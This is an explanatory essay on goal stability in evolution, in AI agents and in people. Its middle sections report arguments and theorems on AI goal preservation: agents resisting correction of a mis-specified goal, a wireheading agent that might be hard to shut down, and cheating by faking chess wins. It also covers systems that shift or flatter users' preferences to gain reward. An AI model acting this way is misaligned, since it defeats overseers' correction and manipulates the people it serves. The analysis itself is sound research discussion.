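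An organism's *fitness* is the number of offspring we can expect it to leave. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance, a result he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. For example, if half the zebras in a herd are fast with a fitness of 1.1, half are slow with a fitness of 0.9, and all reproduce by copying themselves, the average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation 55% are fast, so the average rises to 1.01, an increase equal to the variance.

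Average fitness can't keep rising, even though natural selection looks like a system climbing a ranking. A population whose size is steady over the long run has an average fitness of about 1, so something has to cancel the gains from selection. Fisher called this offsetting change the deterioration of the environment, and he included in it the improvement of competitors and enemies. If greater speed raises the zebras' average fitness to 1.01, but lions also get faster and lower every zebra's fitness by 0.01, the average returns to 1. George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes directly, with the environment treated as constant. On that reading, the theorem leaves open whether average fitness will rise.

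In some cases selection itself lowers average fitness. Suppose a share p of the trees in a forest are tall. Tall trees shade the others but have to grow a thick trunk, so a tall tree has a fitness of 1.1 − 0.2p and a short one 1 − 0.3p. Tall trees are always fitter and eventually take over, but average fitness falls throughout, from 1 when all the trees are short to 0.9 when all are tall. At the halfway point, one generation of selection adds 0.006 to the average, as Fisher's theorem requires, and the extra shade subtracts 0.010. The all-tall state is still a target, because the forest returns to it if someone plants some short trees, even though it isn't the state with the highest average fitness.

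The formula for the lag applies when the change comes from outside. Suppose the best beak length for a species of bird rises by 0.01 mm per generation as its food changes, and selection closes 5% of the gap each generation. The average beak will then trail the best one by 0.2 mm. A faster change or a smaller supply of useful variation makes the lag larger. If the lag becomes so large that the birds leave fewer than one surviving offspring each, the population shrinks and eventually dies out, as we would also expect from Flint's term for leaving the basin.

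In the discussion below Flint's essay, a reader passed on a colleague's proposal for fitting natural selection into the definition. The basin would be all arrangements of matter on a planet that count as living, and the target would be those in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. Predators and prey, for example, evolve to be about equally matched, since a predator that ate all its prey would die out too. The colleague added that life can be in balance in many ways and that selection happened to reach one that included intelligence, so it is wrong to say that selection optimized for it.

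The point about intelligence seems right, but the proposed target is so broad that a planet with only bacteria could qualify. Stability is also a weak criterion, because Flint's billiard balls would qualify if the target were "wherever things stop changing". The proposal would need evidence that life returns to some narrower set of arrangements after a disturbance.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that evolutionary change creates opportunities without optimizing for any criterion set in advance. He rejects the claim that the brain evolved for language, because language didn't exist before there were speakers and so can't have been the criterion by which selection shaped the brain. This is a good argument against a fixed goal, but it doesn't exclude a target that relates organisms to their surroundings, as the curve x = √c relates the estimate to the constant. One candidate is the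 set of populations in which no rare new type would do better than the existing types. The all-tall forest belongs to this set, since a lone short tree would have a fitness of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for its neighbours.

Organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so the population keeps changing its own goal variable. In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a case among side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' large territories to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow males out. Each type does best when the type it beats is common, and over several years each became the most common in turn. In the simplest model of such a contest, the proportions of the three types cycle forever, and a disturbance moves them to a different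 cycle. Selection favours some type at every moment, but the population doesn't tend toward any small set of proportions.

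## Would a capable optimizer keep its goals fixed?

An agent that plans can foresee changes in its own goals and may act to prevent them, whereas natural selection cannot anticipate how today's winners will change what it favours tomorrow. Acting to keep one's present goals as they are is called *goal preservation*. An agent that does this would be like a version of Flint's square-root program that wrote its own line to restore the constant to 2. If capable agents generally preserve their goals, their targets will stay fixed, and a definition built for fixed targets will suit them well.

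### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will try to protect their utility functions. An agent that keeps its goal will go on working toward it capably, whereas if it loses the goal, perhaps nobody will. The agent judges these two futures by its present goal, so keeping the goal nearly always looks better, even if the agent has no special attachment to it. The usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want people killed and can see that he would kill them if he took it.

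The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an agent's preservation of its final goals *goal-content integrity*. He treats it as a case of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The case for goal preservation therefore can't depend on the goal being good, and has to work as well for an agent that wants paperclips as for a pacifist.

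Keeping a goal is only a means of achieving it, so an optimizer can sometimes serve its goal better by changing it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI built to make paperclips that is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It should choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has. But suppose a more powerful AI captures it and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal. If obeying would leave more paperclips in the world than refusing, it should obey.

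Bargains are a less exotic exception. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. Alice and Bob, for example, couldn't rely on their bet about the cake while the loser could reopen it. If both visibly acquired a strong wish to keep their word, the bet would stand without deposits, and each would be better off as judged by their current tastes in cake. Omohundro gives a similar example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), in which criminal systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration.

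These changes work only if they are genuine and other parties can tell that they are. A genuine change also lasts after the reason for making it is gone, so a system that adds law-abiding terms to its goals to avoid being locked up will still have them when nobody is left who could lock it up.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less.

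Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. The interface has a bug that lets the program submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on this, suppose that it plays one game a day and that a win scores 1. With its present goal it wins 80% of its games. After the change it would have no reason to play well and would win 10%. Each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents, which value the change differently:

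| Agent | Judges later games by | Expects them to go as if played by | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either version of itself | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed self | 8 | 1 |

The *hedonistic agent* changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that, by this agent's standard, no policy is better than always switching to the utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. After the switch, every position on the board is equally good to the agent, so by Yudkowsky's measure it achieves zero bits of optimization whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and might be hard to stop.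 In milder cases, it wouldn't care whether someone shut it down.

The *ignorant agent* judges outcomes by its present goal, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if that goal changes. It is therefore indifferent to the change, and may alter its goal or damage its own circuits by accident. Designers are likely to produce such an agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world.

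Only the *realistic agent* has a reason to refuse. It chooses the action with the highest value of

E[u(now) + γ·u(one step later) + γ²·u(two steps later) + …]

where u is its present utility function throughout, γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), and the expectation takes into account what its changed self would really do. The theorem is that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

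The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would choose a worse action in some situation that might come up next. It could instead take the same outward action now and keep its old policy. That would do better in that situation and at least as well in all the others, so adopting the new policy can't be optimal. The argument holds only if the agent's utility and beliefs don't depend on the modification itself, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

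Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves at least one optimal policy leaves the goal alone, and that even the ignorant agent has such a policy. Their own theorem applies to every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties at random.

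The theorem still allows some changes. A realistic agent may rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a different utility function that leads to the same choices in every situation it will actually reach. It may also cheat by altering the chess program to report false wins, since this leaves its utility function unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that other people make. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its original goal, since that is the standard it uses. The theorem is useful mostly because it identifies two conditions: the agent must foresee how a change would affect its behaviour, and must judge the result by its current goal.

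An agent that meets both conditions will resist correction if its designers specified the wrong goal. If its utility function is set to change as it learns what people want, it will also prefer to become an agent that doesn't learn. Designers can avoid this by giving it a fixed goal that refers to people's wishes, such as "build what the clients want". New information then changes the agent's beliefs about what the clients want, but not its goal.

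Goals can also change through physical damage, but digital error correction could in principle keep them stable for very long periods. For example, a system could store three copies of its goal and use a majority vote at each check to restore the original. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the vote can fail only when at least two copies are corrupted, which happens about three times in a million checks.

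### Do agents with fixed goals arise?

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal would try to keep it, but asked why anyone should expect such agents to exist. According to nostalgebraist, much writing about advanced AI assumes a "wrapper", an outermost loop that aims at one final goal and decides when to use each of the system's abilities. Using an ability may involve other goals, such as winning at chess, but nothing learned in the process can change the wrapper's goal.

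People don't seem to work like this. Their goals often change, and they often allow or even welcome the change. They can plan across many areas of life, for instance by playing chess for prize money to rent a car, without one goal that governs everything they do. Humans didn't need a wrapper to become far more capable than other apes, so nostalgebraist saw no reason to think that capability requires one. The answer matters for safety because an AI without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

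Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the usual argument doesn't need goals to be stable at the start. He reads Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting goals to start out unstable and then settle, because more stable optimizers have more influence over the future. An agent whose goals keep changing resembles several agents fighting over the same resources. At every moment, it can see that it would achieve more if its goals stopped changing, though its later self will disagree about which goals to keep.

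Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice has reason to chain up or brainwash the werewolf, or to cure herself. Alternatively, the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise, rather than keep undoing each other's actions.

A numerical example shows when the compromise is worth making. Suppose Alice is human for 27 days of a 30-day month. Human Alice values each day with the lamp on at $1, the werewolf values each day with it off at $1, and flipping the switch costs $1 of effort. If they fight, human Alice gets 27 − 1 = $26 a month and the werewolf gets 3 − 1 = $2. If they leave the lamp on all month, human Alice gets $30 and the werewolf gets nothing. Human Alice could then leave out steaks worth $3 for the werewolf, and both would be $1 better off than if they fought. But if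 flipping the switch took no effort, human Alice would gain $3 from leaving the lamp on and the werewolf would lose $3, so there would be no surplus to share.

The gain therefore comes entirely from ending the fight, much as contracts between subagents with vetoes help only if the vetoes cause some waste. The two sides also need a way to hold each other to the agreement. Human Alice could take the steaks away after the full moon, and she has 27 days a month to build a cage. Bensinger's argument gives an unstable agent a reason to settle its internal conflict, but the two sides' bargaining power determines whether they compromise or one side wins.

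Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued that a learning system has something closer to a spread of values than a set of separate goals that it either has or lacks. In his view, the situation determines which values are active, and the spread shifts as the system meets new situations. Its existing values may even give it a reason to adopt a new one. For example, someone whose values are "don't steal", "don't kill" and "be nice" gets little help from them in choosing a charity, so she might consider adopting classical utilitarianism, which says to do whatever produces the most happiness.

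But utilitarianism also applies to stealing and killing. Pope describes a negotiation in which she looks for cases where the new value conflicts with the old ones. Each time she finds one, she can modify the new value, limit it to certain situations, or reject it. She may end up with a rule-based or preference-based form of utilitarianism. Pope thinks most learning systems with values would do something similar.

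Pope and Bensinger disagree less about the outcome than this suggests. Pope also expects that sufficiently intelligent parts of a system would agree on a Pareto-optimal policy, which would make the system behave as if it had a utility function. Omohundro too expects systems to clarify their goals before those goals become fixed. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he imagines a chess player that should also play checkers and has to decide how to weigh the two games. The goals such a system then protects depend partly on how it weighed them.

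As nostalgebraist said, humans are evidence that an agent can become very capable while its goals shift. They are weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could edit its own goals, because people can't easily do that. Such an agent might still leave its particular values open to change and protect only the procedure for revising them. A school that votes on its priorities every five years does the same when it resists any attempt to cancel the vote. The voting rule stays fixed while the priorities change, so stability alone doesn't imply a single final goal.

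### Plans that reverse themselves

An agent can also come to disagree with its later self when nothing about it has changed. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz asked when people will carry out the plans they make. Suppose a builder may take $600 on day 10 or $1,000 on day 12, and the present value of a payment to her is

amount ÷ (1 + days until it arrives)

This is *hyperbolic discounting*. The value falls steeply over the first few days and more gently after that. Her preference between the payments then depends on when she considers them:

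| Day | Value of $600 on day 10 | Value of $1,000 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 76.9 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 600 | 333 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the larger payment. By day 8 she is indifferent, and on day 10 she takes the $600. Her formula has not changed, and she has learned nothing new.

If she instead multiplied the value by 0.8 for each day of delay, the ratio of the $1,000's value to the earlier payment's would always be 640 (1,000 × 0.8²) to 600, and she would wait. When the weight on a payment depends only on its delay, plans are certain to stay consistent only if each extra day reduces the weight by the same factor. Everitt and colleagues use a constant factor, so their realistic agent never has this reason to distrust its later self.

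Strotz's remedy was *precommitment*, which means restricting one's later choices in advance. On day 0 the builder could instruct her clients to pay her only on day 12. A binding instruction would be worth 76.9 − 54.5 = 22.4 to her that day, so she would pay up to $22 for it. On day 10, however, she would pay up to $266 to cancel it, so the instruction has to be very hard to reverse, like the ropes that held Odysseus to the mast while his ship passed the Sirens. A commentary on Bostrom from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the similar example of smokers who want to quit and set up incentives and constraints for their future selves.

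Precommitment requires foresight. Suppose the clients won't accept an instruction, but on day 0 a bank offers to buy her claim for $800, payable on day 12, and the sale is final. The offer is worth 800 ÷ 13 = 61.5 to her on day 0. If she expects to stick to her plan, as Everitt's ignorant agent would, she turns the offer down because the plan is worth 76.9, and she ends up with the $600, which was worth only 54.5 on day 0. If she predicts her own behaviour correctly, as the realistic agent would, she sells.

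Suppose she could edit her own preferences. On day 0 she would replace "days until it arrives" in her formula with "days from day 0". This would give her a *time-indexed objective*, a single fixed objective that specifies in advance what she wants at each time. She would then wait for the $1,000. Preserving her goal requires changing her formula, because the formula would otherwise reverse her present ranking.

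But if she hadn't made the edit on day 0, she would have wanted to fix her preferences on day 9, when she already preferred the $600. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes how theorists model such a person as a series of selves, or "timeslices", who face much the same cooperation problems as separate people. All the builder's selves may agree that settled preferences would be useful, but the earliest self able to make the edit decides which preferences they get.

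### The timing argument

Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires even this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom appeal only to means-rationality, because their claim is meant to hold whatever an agent's ends are. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Before the change, it can do everything else needed to pursue the goal, and after the change, it no longer has that goal and so doesn't need to take any means to it.

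A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so it stays half blue. According to the timing argument, she wasn't irrational on either day.

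The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided, on the first day, not to press the button. She still wanted the wall blue then, and knew it wouldn't be blue unless she kept wanting it. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means to her end, and she did not take it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They accept that Marian would normally be irrational if she made sure on the first day that she would lack something she needed on the second, such as paint. They make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because she then fails at the goal only after she no longer has it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the means to a goal, whether or not the failure comes later.

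The dispute is partly about what means-rationality requires. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, the philosopher Jonathan Way defends the view that one must either intend the necessary means or not intend the end. On this view, Marian would break no rule if she gave up the wall as soon as she decided against the button. But she goes on painting, so for the rest of the day she intends the end while refusing a means she knows is necessary. The wide-scope view therefore seems to give a better defense to someone who drops a goal at once than to someone who lets it lapse later.

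The exception for goals is also hard to defend when the goal concerns a future state of the world. Marian wants the wall to be blue, and its colour on the second day doesn't depend on what she wants by then. In another example from the discussion, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. If she wanted on Monday never to refuse cake, dropping the goal leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. Southan counts no failures in either case, since if she drops the goal, it is no longer hers when she refuses the cake.

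These two ways of counting correspond to different sums over future states:

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

Here sₜ is the state at time t, V₀ is the agent's present way of scoring states, and Vₜ is the one it will have at time t. An agent that maximizes the sum with V₀ throughout is Everitt's realistic agent, and it will protect its goal except in cases like the ultimatum. An agent that maximizes the sum with Vₜ will want to change to a goal that is very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan denies that the timing argument is about either agent. Its conclusion is only that changing the goal wouldn't be irrational, not that an agent will change it.

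Other readers thought the argument fits *myopic agents*, which look only one step ahead. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has two actions that each make 10 paperclips in the next step, but one also changes its goal to baking cakes. The maximizer is indifferent between them if it looks only one step ahead, but if it looks two steps ahead, it keeps its goal because that yields 20 paperclips instead of 10.

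Even an agent that looks two steps ahead may drop part of its goal. Suppose it wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and its best plan is to gather materials and then make paperclips. If killing someone wouldn't yield more paperclips at the second step, the agent loses nothing within those two steps by dropping the rule against killing. It doesn't consider the third step, when the danger comes.

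Southan replied that whether an agent is myopic is irrelevant to the argument, and that the real disagreement may be over what it is to have a goal. That seems right, and it suggests that the argument holds for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. A thirsty person wants water, but she has no reason to stay thirsty in order to keep drinking, and she loses nothing by her own standards if the thirst goes away. If an AI's final goals were all like this, means-rationality alone wouldn't make it protect them. Southan and colleagues could also be right that the concept of having a goal doesn't by itself rule out such a system.

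But Omohundro's conclusion still holds for agents whose goals are about the future state of the world. In the discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. A building crew that wants the house to be standing next year, rather than just feeling like working on it each morning, has a reason to refuse a pill that would make it lose interest.

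## By which goals should a system be judged if its goals change?

If an agent keeps its goals from changing, we can judge it by the same goals throughout. If its goals change, we have to choose a standard, and the same behavior can count as a success or a failure depending on which one we choose.

Suppose Maya values a hiking holiday at 10 and an opera holiday at 2. If she took a music course first, she would value hiking at 3 and opera at 12. There are four ways things could go:

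| Choice | Value by her goals before the course | Value by the goals she holds on holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the course, go hiking | 10 | 10 |
| Skip the course, go to the opera | 2 | 2 |
| Take the course, go hiking | 10 | 3 |
| Take the course, go to the opera | 2 | 12 |

Maya will go hiking if she skips the course and to the opera if she takes it, so her choice is between the first row and the last. By her original goals, skipping the course is better, 10 to 2. If we instead score each life by the goals she holds while living it, taking the course is better, 12 to 10. In Yudkowsky's bits, taking the course and going to the opera scores 0 by the first standard, because none of the four lives is worse, and 2 by the second, because it is the best of the four.

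We can treat the goals at successive times as parts of a composite objective. Hiking then scores (10, 3) and opera (2, 12), so both are Pareto-optimal, and we could choose between them with a weighted sum. But the two clients who want different houses exist whichever house the crew builds, whereas the Maya who loves opera exists only if she takes the course. The objectives we have to combine therefore depend on the choice they are supposed to guide.

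Comparing 12 with 10 also assumes that Maya's numbers mean the same thing before and after the course. If we instead gave each version of her 1 for her favourite holiday and 0 for the other, both lives would score 1.

### Systems that can change the goals they serve

The choice of standard matters more when a system can influence the goals of the person it works for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of *cognitive states*. Each cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function.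 The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

If a policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, it is the natural choice. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

In their main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he values a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. As a believer, he values a step without them at −100 and a step with them at 100. Each version of him applies his own values to every step, including steps at which he would be the other version.

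Let each step be a day, let aₜ be the system's action on day t, and let θₜ be the user's cognitive state when that day begins. Over three days, three possible standards are

initial reward = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₁) + R(a₃, θ₁)

real-time reward = R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃)

final reward = R(a₁, θ₄) + R(a₂, θ₄) + R(a₃, θ₄)

where R(a, θ) is the value that the user in state θ gives to action a. If he starts in his natural state, the totals are:

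| Standard | Never show conspiracy theories | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |

Real-time reward subtracts 100 for the user's objection on the first day, but his approval on the next two days more than makes up for it. Over only two days, showing him the theories would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so influencing him gives the higher total from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for problems with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change.

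Designers who assume that preferences are fixed may adopt one of these standards without noticing. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks counts each click as the user makes it, so it roughly maximizes real-time reward. Training also favours changing the user's taste to one that produces more clicks, though the designers may think of clicks as evidence of a stable taste. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a language model's answers after reading them, and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues consider this closest to final reward, which would help explain why such models flatter people. Both matches depend on simplifying assumptions, but the incentive to change people's preferences can arise without anyone intending it.

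A system that maximizes initial reward gains nothing by making the user easier to please, which may make it seem safer. But if the user already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and will convert him again if he ever stops believing them. It can also push people away from the goals it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial reward will urge him to become a poet and then keep him one, however miserable he is.

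### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare these three standards with five others:

| Standard | Goals used to judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at the time | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Can prevent the person from changing their mind |
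| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at that time without the system | Gives no credit for improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at the time, provided that they develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
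| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

Myopic reward prevents the system from planning to convert the user over three days, but it also favours clickbait, because the reward includes the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust.

*ParetoUD* is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires a policy π to do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have:

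EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state θ. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose a Pareto-optimal one. If inaction means letting Maya skip the course and go hiking, the system must not steer her to the course and the opera, because that scores 2 instead of 10 by her original goals. But suppose the system could arrange a hike to an open-air opera, and the values of the two activities add. The trip would be worth 12 by her original goals and 15 by her later ones, compared with 10 and 3 for hiking alone, so the system could offer it.

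The test is strict partly because it counts the preferences of people who may never exist. Suppose the system could teach its user to check sources. The user would welcome this in his natural state, but if the system had made him a believer in conspiracy theories, he might hate it even more than seeing no conspiracy theories. The test would then require the system to leave him alone, because of an objection he would have only if the system made him a believer.

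Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. Their small invented examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Constrained real-time reward recommended inaction or its nearest equivalent in all five examples, and ParetoUD did so in four. Inaction often seemed acceptable in those cases, but it would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy program, which people use because they want to change.

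A better formula may not solve the problem either. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energized, she wants the nudges, even for days when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy example. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert the user, though some would call the nudge paternalistic. A standard that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases.

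Changing goals can still form a single objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, one can rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward by including the history in the state. But this rewriting works equally well for every way of scoring histories, so it doesn't help to choose one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this framework in *Constructive Alignment*. Their objection that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD isn't quite right. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second if another policy is better by some reward functions and worse by none, as the open-air opera is. Their practical worry that the rule would often recommend inaction still seems justified.

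Kanwal and Tran propose maximizing an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole history, with limits on how the system may change the person. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the history not rate too badly by the person's final preferences. A thoroughly converted believer would endorse his own conversion, so this limit can't prevent manipulation by itself. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, and somebody has to decide how strict each limit should be.

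Another approach is to judge how satisfied each party is over a whole history instead of one output at a time. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that does this. If we treated Maya's earlier and later selves as the parties, a year of hiking followed by a year of opera might satisfy both, even though neither year would do so alone.

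### Does a whole life have one objective?

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people who foresee that their own values will change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

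Ordinarily, a person can release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit suggests that the wife might reasonably think that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it. On this view, the nobleman's life contains two selves with different objectives, and she serves the young man's when she refuses the middle-aged man. This is the initial standard again, but it now rests on a claim about who has the goals. The claim that there are two selves is more plausible for a man who loses the ideals he regards as essential to him than for Maya, who would only change her taste in holidays.

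Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also divides a life into selves, but thinks that they should decide as a group. He compares a person to a university, which lasts for centuries while its members come and go. The present self is like its chief executive and makes decisions on behalf of all the members. It should rely on its own current beliefs about what will happen, but for values it should use a weighted average:

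U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is a complete course of events, Uᵢ(s) is the value the person would give s at time i if s happened, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose Maya's present self has weight α, and all her later selves together have 1 − α. If she skips the course, her values never change, so every self rates her life 10. If she takes it and goes to the opera, the weighted average is 2α + 12(1 − α), or 12 − 10α. This is more than 10 only if α is less than 0.2. If she weights ten years equally, including the present one, α is 0.1 and taking the course averages 11, compared with 10 for skipping it.

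*Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, gives a reason to weigh past and future values that we don't share now, and compares it to a moral duty. Our decisions affect our future selves, and our past selves may have made sacrifices for us. The comparison works best for a future self who will exist whatever we do. It is less convincing for the Maya who loves opera, because if Maya skips the course, no opera lover will exist to be disappointed.

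The weights also affect whether a person has one objective for life. In a modern relative of Parfit's case, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He expects that when he retires, he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose he now values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 6, and will value them at 4 and 9 once he has retired:

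| Who decides, and with what weights | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Either self, with equal weights | 7 | 7.5 |
| Present self, giving itself 0.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Retired self, giving itself 0.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 |

If Fernando's present and retired selves are weighted equally, both choose the children, and he has a single objective throughout. If each self gives itself more weight, the present self signs the agreement and the retired self wishes he hadn't. Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the deciding self is connected to each of the others, through sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, and shared values. These connections differ from one self to the next, so his theory gives a person a definite objective at each moment, but that objective may change during their life.

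Maya can't decide whether to take the course by asking which choice she will be glad to have made, because she would be glad of either. If she takes it, she will go to the opera, which she will then value at 12, instead of hiking, which she will then value at 3. If she skips it, she will go hiking, which she will still value at 10, instead of to the opera, which she will still value at 2.

Pettigrew also has an example in which the choice that a person would be glad of is clearly worse. A cafeteria offers two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet (worth, say, 8 to you) and love chocolate ice cream even more (10), and you then get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both the sorbet (−10) and, slightly less, the ice cream (−8), and you then get the ice cream. The first menu is better because you will enjoy your dessert, even though you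 will wish you had the other one, while the second gives you a horrible dessert, even though you will be glad you didn't get the sorbet. A strict requirement of reflective endorsement could favour the second menu, if swapping desserts counts as a readily available alternative.

All these calculations assume that Maya knows how much she would come to value the opera. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's largest choices, such as whether to have a child, we can't know beforehand how much we would value the result. Only the experience itself can teach us what it is like, and it also changes what we care about. If so, a person can't work out in advance which choice is best by her later values, even if she is sure that those are the right values to use. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who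 she would become.

In Pettigrew's method, a person assigns probabilities to her future values, as she would to anything else she is uncertain about. Suppose Maya asks people who have taken the course and concludes that she has a 70% chance of coming to value opera at 12 and a 30% chance of valuing both holidays at 4. By the goals she would hold on holiday, the course is then worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.6, slightly less than the 10 she gets by skipping it. Paul is concerned that someone who decides this way relies on facts about other people instead of on her own understanding of what her life would be like. That may be a good reason for Maya to find the decision unsatisfying, but she can still make it. Paul's argument shows that a life might have a single objective that the person can't use when she most needs it.

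Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) questions whether Maya's original goals are as definite as the number 2 makes them seem. Callard writes about people who work toward values they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate music. The student already suspects that she is missing something. She may have to promise herself a treat to get through the early lessons, but she knows the treat is a poor substitute for the reason she hopes to acquire. Callard calls such incomplete reasons *proleptic*.

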